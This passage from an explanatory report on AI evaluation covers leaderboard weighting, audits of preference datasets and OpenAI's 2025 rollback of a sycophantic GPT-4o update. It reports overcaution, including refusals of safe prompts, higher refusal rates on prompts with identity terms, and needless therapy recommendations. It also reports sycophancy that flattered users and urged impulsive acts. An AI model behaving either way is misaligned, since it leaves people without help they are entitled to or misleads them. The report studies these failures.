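| OpenLLM (first version) | 0.82 | 54% |

For OpenLLM, Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 models, and the worst weights moved one of them about 85 places. Even when no task could lose more than half its influence, the worst weights reversed the order of 13 percent of pairs and moved one model about 45 places. A search found these extremes, and someone choosing sensible weights would be unlikely to produce them.

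A test designer can make a ranking perfectly stable by copying one task many times, so stability under new weights doesn't show that a test is broad. When a designer adds tasks because they reveal different strengths, the weights matter more, and the designer needs a reason for choosing them.

Some leaderboards count how often each model beats the others on a task instead of averaging scores. Zhang and Hardt show that this makes the order of two models depend on which other models take part. In their example, two of three models tie for first after nine tasks, with ten wins each. A fourth model is then added, and the original three keep the same order on every task. The two that were tied now have 16 and 19 wins, because one beats the fourth model more often than the other does. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that voting systems can't avoid every problem of this kind, and Zhang and Hardt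 adapt his theorem to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates.

### Discounting near-duplicates

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the rankings on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96, so the leaderboard counts almost the same ability twice among its six benchmarks. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) propose a weighting method that reduces this effect. They collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Developers report scores on only some benchmarks, so about 90 percent of the pairs of configuration and benchmark have no score.

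The method has two parts. For each benchmark, a program fits a curve that gives the expected score of a model with a given general ability, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale. The program also measures how similar the benchmarks' written descriptions are, from near 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. The weight of a benchmark is then

weight = 1 / (1 + the sum of its similarities to all other benchmarks).

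A benchmark with no similarity to the others gets a weight of 1. Two benchmarks with a similarity of 0.5 to each other get 0.67 each, or 1.33 together. Five identical listings get one fifth each, so copying a benchmark doesn't increase its total weight. Nash averaging also splits weight among copies, but it uses models' scores, while this method uses only descriptions of the benchmarks.

Lin and Lin tested the new weights by adding four copies of a benchmark, repeating this separately for eight benchmarks. With equal weights on the same ability scale, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. With the new weights, they moved an average of 0.63 places, although one model still moved 44.

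The advantage disappeared when only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on the copies. Models then moved by 0.76 places on average, compared with 0.68 under equal weights. This happened because the five listings split the benchmark's weight, so a model with a score only on the original got a fifth of the intended weight. When the researchers instead calculated each model's weights from the benchmarks it reports, average movement fell to 0.15 places.

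The new weights made rankings more stable but hardly more accurate. Lin and Lin hid groups of related benchmarks, ranked the models on the rest, and checked how well this ranking matched the hidden results. In their larger comparison, the correlation was 0.802 with the new weights and 0.799 with equal ones. Using all the available benchmarks instead of a selected ten raised the correlation more, by 0.036. The method also doesn't balance broad subjects. Twenty programming tests with clearly different descriptions would keep most of their weight, so programming could still count for far too much.

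### Leaderboards with weights that users choose

Different users need different weights, so some researchers let users choose their own. A simple way is to publish a separate ranking for each kind of prompt, but rare kinds provide too little data. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a database query language, which accounts for 0.6 percent of Chatbot Arena's prompts. A stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, so the site would have to collect up to about a million votes in total.

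They instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to read a prompt and predict a score for each of 130 models. If models A and B have predicted scores a and b, then

chance that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b)).

This gives a ranking for a single prompt. To produce a ranking for a company, the method predicts the votes on each prompt the company's staff have sent and fits one ranking to all those predictions, so the staff's prompts determine the weights.

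On 41,507 votes that the system hadn't seen, its predictions were better than those from the overall leaderboard, and the improvement was several times as large as the leaderboard's advantage over guessing. Frick and colleagues also built a router that sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted result. It reached first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025, 25 rating points above the best single model. Under the usual rating formula, a lead of that size means winning about 54 percent of head-to-head votes, so the gain from choosing a model for each prompt was modest.

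Jung and colleagues let people set the weights by hand. Their interface divides LMArena's prompts into 53 categories and 400 finer ones. Users can read example prompts, include or exclude any category and give some double weight, and the ranking updates as they change the selection. These choices can greatly change a specialised model's rank. For instance, minimax-m1 ranks 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

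Ten professionals and graduate students tried the interface for a task such as choosing a tutoring chatbot. One, who had considered Claude Opus the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better in the categories they had picked. Another disregarded a model's 100 percent win rate in a mathematics education category because there were too few votes. The study shows how people use such a tool, but not whether they end up with better models.

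Users who can see the ranking while choosing weights can easily adjust them until their preferred model wins. Jung and colleagues warn that users may build in narrow goals or their organisation's biases. A team can reduce this risk by writing down its weights before seeing any results. New weights also can't fix a poor scoring criterion. When one answer to a mathematics problem was right and the other wrong, LMArena's voters picked the right one only 74 percent of the time, so a user who gives mathematics more weight also gives more weight to those mistaken votes.

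### How much of a ranking survives

Much of the evidence suggests that the weight given to each test matters little for broad comparisons, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models on twelve tests, where the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. Researchers often summarise such correlations with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain differences in scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a single factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a related method gives 90 percent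 for 19 models on five benchmarks.

Many changes to the mix also leave the order of models largely the same. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard, about 97 percent of all pairs of models kept their order, and nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* acknowledges that the overall shape of a leaderboard can stay the same when the mix changes. Even the odd subject weights in MMLU may do little harm to broad rankings, since model rankings on any two of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.95 on average.

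Two tests can correlate highly and still rank many pairs of models differently. If scores on the tests are roughly normally distributed and correlate at 0.73, about one pair in four changes order from one test to the other. At 0.96, about one pair in eleven does. Most of these reversals involve models of similar general ability, because a very weak model seldom beats a very strong one at anything. Large samples mix small models with large ones, so they contain many pairs of very unequal ability. In one factor analysis that *One Capability or Many?* describes, the general factor tracked the number of parameters, a measure of model size.

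The correlations can be much weaker among the few strong candidates that someone choosing a model usually compares. Removing MMLU-Pro from the Open LLM Leaderboard dropped the top model to fourth, even though nearly all pairs of models kept their order. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini find that rankings vary substantially between MMLU subjects and that this matters when identifying the best models.

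Sha and Zhao measured how this changes along the leaderboard. They split the differences between models into independent directions and calculated

effective number of dimensions = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the share of the variation that lies along one direction. The result is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 6 if it is spread evenly over six. For all 4,576 models it was 1.7, so the six benchmarks provided fewer than two benchmarks' worth of independent information. It was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 for a group in the upper middle, and rose again to 2.52 among the strongest. The strongest models thus differed from one another in more ways than those just below them, possibly because their developers had trained them for different purposes.

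The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Across the whole leaderboard, MATH and MuSR scores had a correlation of about 0.5, but in a selection of 188 mostly well-known models, it was −0.64. Selection alone can cause this, because if people notice models that are excellent at either mathematics or reading, few models on the list will be poor at both. Sha and Zhao prove that when two benchmarks have a correlation of r, no weighted average can correlate with both at more than √((1 + r) / 2). For r = −0.64 the limit is 0.42, so no total score could represent both abilities well for those 188 models.

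The number of separate abilities researchers find also depends on which tests they include. *One Capability or Many?* mentions an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors instead of one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, although some of its correlations use data from as few as five models.

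These results support using an ordinary leaderboard to rule out weak models. They give little reason to trust it for choosing between models a point or two apart, unless its mix of prompts resembles the intended use.

### Prompts that aren't in the table

Like Nash averaging, all these experiments start from a table of existing results, so they can't give any weight to a kind of prompt that nobody included.

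Suppose one model leads another by 5 points on the existing prompts, and a missing category should make up 10 percent of the test. The corrected lead is 0.9 × 5 points plus a tenth of the lead in the missing category, which could be anything from −100 to 100 points. The corrected lead is therefore between −5.5 and 14.5 points, so either model could be ahead. The second model comes out ahead if it leads by more than 45 points in the missing category, and reweighting the old results can't show whether it does.

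Researchers can gauge the problem indirectly by hiding results they already have. Sha and Zhao ranked the models using every possible set of four of the six benchmarks. The best set reversed the order of about 3 percent of model pairs relative to the full leaderboard, and the worst reversed about 12 percent. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights does. Leaving out IFEval removed the most independent information, because its results were the least like those of the other benchmarks. By the same reasoning, the most damaging prompts to leave out of a test are likely to be those unlike the ones already in it.

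Lin and Lin found a correlation of about 0.80 for hidden benchmarks, but developers had chosen to run and report those benchmarks, so they probably resembled the visible ones more than an entirely neglected kind of prompt would. When Lin and Lin tried the method on 143 tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, using 30 configurations of older models, the correlation with hidden tasks was only about 0.25.

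Most of the benchmarks in these studies also measure ability, such as solving problems or recalling facts. A model can do well on them and still be unwilling to correct a user. For example, the warm-tone training that Ibrahim and colleagues studied barely changed the scores of four of the five models on three standard benchmarks, so no reweighting of those benchmarks would have revealed the harm in those four models.

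## What preference datasets contain and what models learn from them

To train an assistant on a preference dataset, developers usually start with a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. They then train the assistant to write responses that score highly.

The reward model uses the difference between two responses' scores to predict the chance that people prefer one to the other, with the same formula that *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* uses for votes. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Normally every comparison counts equally, so a kind of conversation with few comparisons has little influence on the fit. If a kind of conversation has no comparisons, the reward model can only extrapolate from other kinds, and the assistant then learns from the extrapolated scores.

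### Samples of prompts, responses and people

A preference dataset samples prompts, candidate responses and people, and a gap in any of these samples can hide a failure. Suppose a developer wants to know whether people prefer an assistant that corrects their mistakes. The dataset can't show this if no prompt contains a mistake, or if both candidate responses go along with the mistake, because the judges then have no correction to choose. If the only judges are people who dislike correction, the dataset will reflect their taste rather than that of people in general.

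*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, where a narrow choice of respondents biases the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from existing data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of the prompts. Thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI used in training GPT-4o, have a similar sampling problem because they come only from users who choose to click.

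The best-documented example of all three samples is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They found that a reward model's accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data brings about the same gain. Their reward models were least reliable for very good responses, which they attribute to a lack of such responses in the data. (Good responses are also harder to tell apart, so scarcity may not be the whole reason.)

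They then tested whether a better sample of responses would help. One assistant learned from 44,000 comparisons of responses by an early model. Another learned from the same number of comparisons, but two thirds of them involved responses from improved systems. Crowdworkers preferred the second assistant, so the gain came from what the comparisons contained rather than how many there were.

### How Anthropic collected the Helpful and Harmless data

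Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two replies and picked one to continue from. For the helpfulness part, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Anthropic told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

For the harmlessness part, the workers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. The other reply counts as the preferred one in the dataset. Anthropic deliberately let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

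| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Assistants already trained on human feedback | 22,000 | 0 |

About 73 percent of the comparisons are for helpfulness. The replies in the harmlessness comparisons are much weaker, because about 95 percent of those comparisons come from the early model.

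At one stage, about 20 workers had supplied roughly 80 percent of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and didn't filter workers by the quality of their choices. Researchers at the company later judged some of the same pairs and agreed with the workers about 63 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

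Workers were asked to pick the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from it, so conversations tended to get worse with every turn. As a result, the data contained few examples of how to handle a harmful request well, by explaining what is wrong with it and talking the user out of it. Bai and colleagues explain that a bare refusal, which is easier, was enough for a very good harmlessness score. Some early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

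Anthropic partly fixed the excessive caution by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This made caution count for less but couldn't supply the missing examples, so the researchers recommended collecting new data in which workers pick the best reply.

### What an audit of the dataset found

Developers have used the dataset to train more than 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined its contents in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*.

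The two parts have almost no topics in common. Helpfulness conversations cover topics such as cooking, history and holidays, while harmlessness conversations cover topics such as digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. Among words for groups of people, "old", "young" and "American" are more common in the helpfulness part, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness part. A model could easily learn from this that a mention of Muslims signals a harmful request.

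The harmlessness prompts range from trivial to appalling. One worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, and others asked about violent crimes. The dataset has no label for severity, and every comparison counts the same. Anyone who wanted to give violent crime more weight than pranks would have to label the prompts first.

The auditors then read about 4,200 preferred replies, a random tenth of those in the harmlessness part, and sorted them into three groups.

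| Type of preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: declines for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: nonsense, a repeated question or a failure to understand | 44.5% |
| Harmful: goes along with the request or expresses harmful opinions | 43.7% |

In one harmful example, a user who claims to be a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man. The preferred reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead. The rejected reply proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

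If the sample is typical, the whole harmlessness part has about 5,000 acceptable preferred replies, or roughly 3 percent of all the comparisons in the dataset. The exact share depends on judgment. The auditors labelled each reply once, then relabelled 400 of them as a check. The two sets of labels agreed only moderately (0.50 after correction for chance), but the number of acceptable replies was similar, at 54 in one set and 60 in the other.

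Comparisons can still be useful when few of the replies are acceptable, because a reward model learns from differences, and even a choice between a bad reply and a worse one shows it something about what is better. But such a comparison gives the reward model no example of a good reply, and it may teach the model to favor the wrong trait. When workers repeatedly prefer a confused reply to a toxic one, the reward model may learn that confusion is good. Such choices were probably common because the early model that wrote most of these replies was weak.

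### Training with and without identity terms

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained three old, small models on the dataset, GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose these models because none had extensive safety training that could obscure what it learned from the data. They trained each model on three versions of the data: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version that left out every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They used direct preference optimization, which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

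The researchers then tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that merely sound dangerous.

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
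| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data taught all three models to refuse requests, including many they should have answered. The filter removed only about 4 percent of the training conversations, yet it reduced GPT-2 Large's refusals of safe prompts by almost a third. It also reduced that model's refusals of unsafe prompts by a fifth, which is a drawback. OPT's refusals of both kinds fell by less, and Pythia's refusals of safe prompts stayed about the same.

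These results fit the idea that the models had linked identity terms with harm, but the filter also removed some of the examples that teach refusal, so the models might have refused less of everything. GPT-2 Large and OPT reduced their refusals of safe prompts by a larger proportion than their refusals of unsafe ones, which favours the first explanation, but Pythia did not. A fourth version of the data, with an equal number of other red-teaming conversations removed, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

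The researchers tested this more directly by putting each of the 50 identity terms into questions about discrimination from XSTest. GPT-2 Large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92 percent of the safe versions that mentioned African Americans but only 20 percent of those with "older". Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it also counted confused apologies. When someone asked how to terminate a contract, for example, Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised and replied that it didn't understand. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 percent of GPT-2 Large's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1 percent after training on the helpfulness data alone. The researchers think these apologies probably come from the many confused replies among the preferred responses. A far more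 capable current model might not learn the same habit from the same data.

### Values and reward scores

Another audit sorted the dataset by human values. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) labelled 6,501 examples by hand. Information seeking made up 37 percent, wisdom and knowledge 31 percent, and justice and rights 3.1 percent. They then trained a classifier with about 80 percent accuracy and ran it on the whole dataset and two others. Justice and rights was the least common category in all three, at 1.8 percent in the original dataset, 0.17 percent in a set of instructions answered by GPT-4, and 0.04 percent in OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons.

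At that accuracy, the smallest figures are rough. The figures also reflect the conversations' topics more than people's preferences, because preferred and rejected replies in the Anthropic data have nearly identical proportions of every major value. Justice and rights, for instance, account for 1.76 percent of both. The audit is good evidence that the dataset has few conversations about justice, but it doesn't show that the workers cared little about justice.

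*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained with the Anthropic data and one without, and estimated how many points each version added for various features of a response. Despite the dataset's flaws, training on it did make the model favor harmless responses, as intended. Other features being equal, harmless responses scored 0.85 points lower than harmful ones without the data and 2.09 points higher with it. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

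But the trained version still scored the rejected reply higher in 26 percent of the pairs, and in 8 percent the model had the order right before the extra training and wrong after it. Many of the disputed human choices may have been careless or arbitrary, which would fit the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers, so the reward model did not necessarily fail. GPT-4 Turbo, which labelled the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, agreed with the human choice on 86 percent of the pairs that both versions got right and on only 34 percent of those that both got wrong.

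### When candidate responses are too similar

A dataset can have the right prompts and people and still miss a preference because the candidate responses are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If every candidate is secular, the people who wanted a religious one have to choose by something else, such as length.

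The formula for the reward model shows why more votes don't help. Suppose a response's score is b × x + z, where x is 1 for a religious response and 0 for a secular one, b is the value people place on religious content, and z covers everything else. The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores,

b × (x_A − x_B) + (z_A − z_B).

If both responses are always secular, the first term is always zero, so any value of b fits the data equally well no matter how many people vote. This corresponds to giving a benchmark category zero weight.

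To find out how common the problem is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies to everyday requests, some reflecting traditional values and others secular ones, some stressing security and others self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models, and in English nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular and self-expressive values. By the researchers' measure, the answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

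Most datasets get their candidate replies by independent sampling, running a model several times on the same prompt with some randomness. With four candidates, at least one was traditional only 15 percent of the time, and at least one stressed security 30 percent of the time. If the chance of a traditional reply were the same for every prompt, it would be about 4 percent per draw, and a 60 percent chance of getting at least one would require about 23 candidates.

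Zhang and colleagues reached 60 percent with four replies by asking a single model to write all four at once and to make them represent diverse values, without naming any particular values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Coverage of security rose to 53 percent.

They also checked whether this changes what a model can learn. They took prompts from PRISM, an earlier dataset with a diverse group of participants, and produced three sets of candidate replies: independent samples from one model, the original samples from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. GPT-4o then simulated a person with fixed values, such as traditional ones, and picked the replies that person would prefer. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two sets expressed those values little more than before,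 with win rates against the original model close to chance. Fine-tuning on the negatively correlated samples raised win rates to about 70 to 90 percent.

GPT-4o supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well models would serve real people with those values. It isolates the effect of the candidates, since the prompts and the judge stayed the same. Using 21 models instead of one barely helped, because they all tended to give similar answers.

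The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the opening turn, each person saw three replies written to differ and one ordinary reply. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies, so a developer can see where they disagree.

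The dataset also has gaps. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out that participants marked only the best of four replies, so the order of the other three is unknown, whereas PRISM has a rating from 1 to 100 for each reply. And asking for diverse values doesn't guarantee every useful contrast between the replies. If a user gets a date wrong and all four replies accept it, the dataset won't show whether the user would have liked a correction.

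### Whether raters reward flattery

A common explanation for why assistants flatter users is that people prefer responses that agree with them, and models learn this from preference data. If so, raters should favour agreement in general, even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this at Meta on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, Chatbot Arena votes, and the Community Alignment dataset.

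The analysis includes only conversations in which the user makes a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and scored each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit agreement). The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
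|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common result in all the datasets, and they account for part of the difference between them. With ties excluded, people chose the more agreeable response 59 percent of the time in both older datasets and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment.

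The gaps look different when divided by the kind of claim.

| Kind of claim | Helpful and Harmless | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

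Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user is right. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3 points for the Anthropic data, 2.0 for Chatbot Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment. This is evidence against the idea that raters everywhere reward flattery, but it doesn't show that preference data is free of the problem. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was strongest for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most damage. A small average gap can also matter when an assistant is trained heavily to get a high score. And as Bhattacharjee and colleagues note, a model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims may learn to agree more broadly.

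The mix of prompts may explain part of the difference between the datasets, but it can't explain all of it. Self-perception comes up in 37 percent of the Community Alignment conversations but in only 10 percent of those from Chatbot Arena, and Anthropic's data are mostly about facts. Yet even within the category of invalid moral claims, the datasets differ by 25.7 points. The gap in Community Alignment is also at most 4.1 points for any of the eight kinds of claim the researchers highlight, so no reweighting of those eight could raise its overall gap to Chatbot Arena's 8.6.

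Finer differences in the prompts might still matter. Users who seemed hostile to disagreement tended to prefer agreement more, and Chatbot Arena has the most such users. Among users who seemed open to disagreement and made an invalid claim of any kind, the pattern reverses, with a gap of −3.5 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Language explains little, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment is only 0.7 points.

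The rival explanation is the annotation protocol, meaning who judges and what they think their job is. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they personally like. Anthropic's crowdworkers acted as users and picked the more helpful reply. Community Alignment used paid annotators in a project about differing values, which may have led them to judge more carefully. The candidate responses also differed. Chatbot Arena usually compares replies from two models, while Community Alignment mostly compares replies that one model wrote to differ from each other.

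The figures for single categories are somewhat uncertain. Each rests on more than 100 comparisons, but if a category had barely more than 100, chance alone would typically move its gap by about 7 points. Chance could then easily explain the −2.3, but would be much less likely to explain the +23.4. Two other language models, used as graders, also found the smallest overall gap in Community Alignment, although the graders often disagreed about which of two responses was more agreeable. Some of the researchers had helped build Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result.

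A direct test would show the same prompts and response pairs to different groups of people and give each group different instructions. If the gap changed, the instructions would be the cause. Comparing existing datasets can't settle this, because the prompts, responses, people and instructions all differ at once.

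## Evidence from deployed assistants

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

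### What changed in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains each update on several reward signals, which rate the model's responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, much as category weights shape an evaluation score.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of users, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably added to the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI gives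 no figures for these effects.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI used four main kinds of check before releasing an update.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Datasets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
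| Expert testing | Free conversation between experienced staff and the model | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users who got the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although people at the company had discussed the risk for a while. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their unease against good results everywhere else and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

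The rollout began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also acknowledged that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. A prompt set that matched real use in early 2024 and was left unchanged could therefore have given personal advice too little weight by April 2025.

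### Prompts, scoring criteria and the decision to launch

OpenAI concluded that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. A failure lowers the score only if a prompt triggers it and the scoring criterion penalises it. The prompts may have lacked situations that invite flattery, such as a user enthusiastically describing a risky plan. Or the prompts may have included such situations, but the graders gave good marks to warm, agreeable answers.

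The scoring criterion was probably the main problem in the A/B test. The prompts came from real users, so the test very likely included requests for personal advice if that had become a common use. But OpenAI judged the results by ratings, preferences and usage, and a user who enjoys flattery may well give it a thumbs-up, so more requests for advice would not have fixed the problem. Thumbs ratings had also been a reward signal in training, so a good result partly meant that the model had learned to please the people who rate answers.

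OpenAI's published account doesn't show whether the prompts in its offline evaluations could have revealed the sycophancy. OpenAI could find out by running the withdrawn version and its predecessor on those prompts and grading both sets of answers for sycophancy, but it reports no such comparison. A clearly worse result for the withdrawn version would mean that the prompts were adequate and only the grading criterion was missing, while equal results would mean that the prompts hadn't triggered the failure.

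OpenAI's decision to launch also contributed. The testers had noticed something that didn't show up in the metrics, and OpenAI could have delayed the update to investigate. Delaying was a less obvious choice at the time than it is in hindsight, because "slightly off" was a vague warning and a company that held back every update some testers disliked would release very few. A sycophancy score would have given the testers a more specific objection. The case is good evidence of a gap in OpenAI's evaluations, but it doesn't establish that adding personal-advice prompts would have prevented the release.

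### What OpenAI has added to its release tests

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over concerns such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, includes a sycophancy test that uses a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad response. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's reasoning model 0.040 and its fast model 0.052, which is 64 percent below GPT-4o's score. Early A/B tests randomly sampled the fast model's responses to real users. In these tests, sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

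The two measurements agree fairly well, which suggests that the fixed messages represent much of what happens in real use. But the measurements may not be fully independent. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5, and if the same kind of grader produced all these results, they would share its mistakes. In addition, the baseline was the GPT-4o version in use that summer, which was already less sycophantic than the one OpenAI had withdrawn.

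The same report describes emotional dependency and mental distress as important but hard to measure, partly because they seem to be rare. Two months later, OpenAI published tests for both in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The emotional reliance test checks for replies that encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and the mental health test covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. Self-harm, the other focus of OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, already had tests. OpenAI ran the new tests on ChatGPT's default model from August, which people had been using for weeks. Its replies were acceptable 50.7 percent of the time on emotional reliance and 27.3 percent on mental health. The updated model from October reached 97.6 and 92.6 percent.

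OpenAI had built these tests around cases in which its existing models responded badly, so low scores were likely and don't mean that the August model failed most distressed users. But the eleven older categories in the same group of tests gave little sign of these problems. OpenAI reports each category separately, but a plain average shows how much difference the two additions make.

| | August model | October model | Improvement |
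|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 11 older categories | 81.0% | 86.4% | 5.4 points |
| Average of all 13 categories | 74.6% | 87.8% | 13.2 points |

With the new categories, the improvement looks more than twice as large, although both rows describe the same two models.

OpenAI also tests its models in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies and deliberately makes the conversation difficult. By March 2026, OpenAI was publishing results from these tests. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that 90.1 percent of the new GPT-5.6 Sol's messages in the self-harm conversations were acceptable, compared with 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. Yet tests with real users had shown no increase in bad responses. OpenAI said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users may have created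 situations that real users rarely create, or the failures may have been too rare to show up in the tests with real users.

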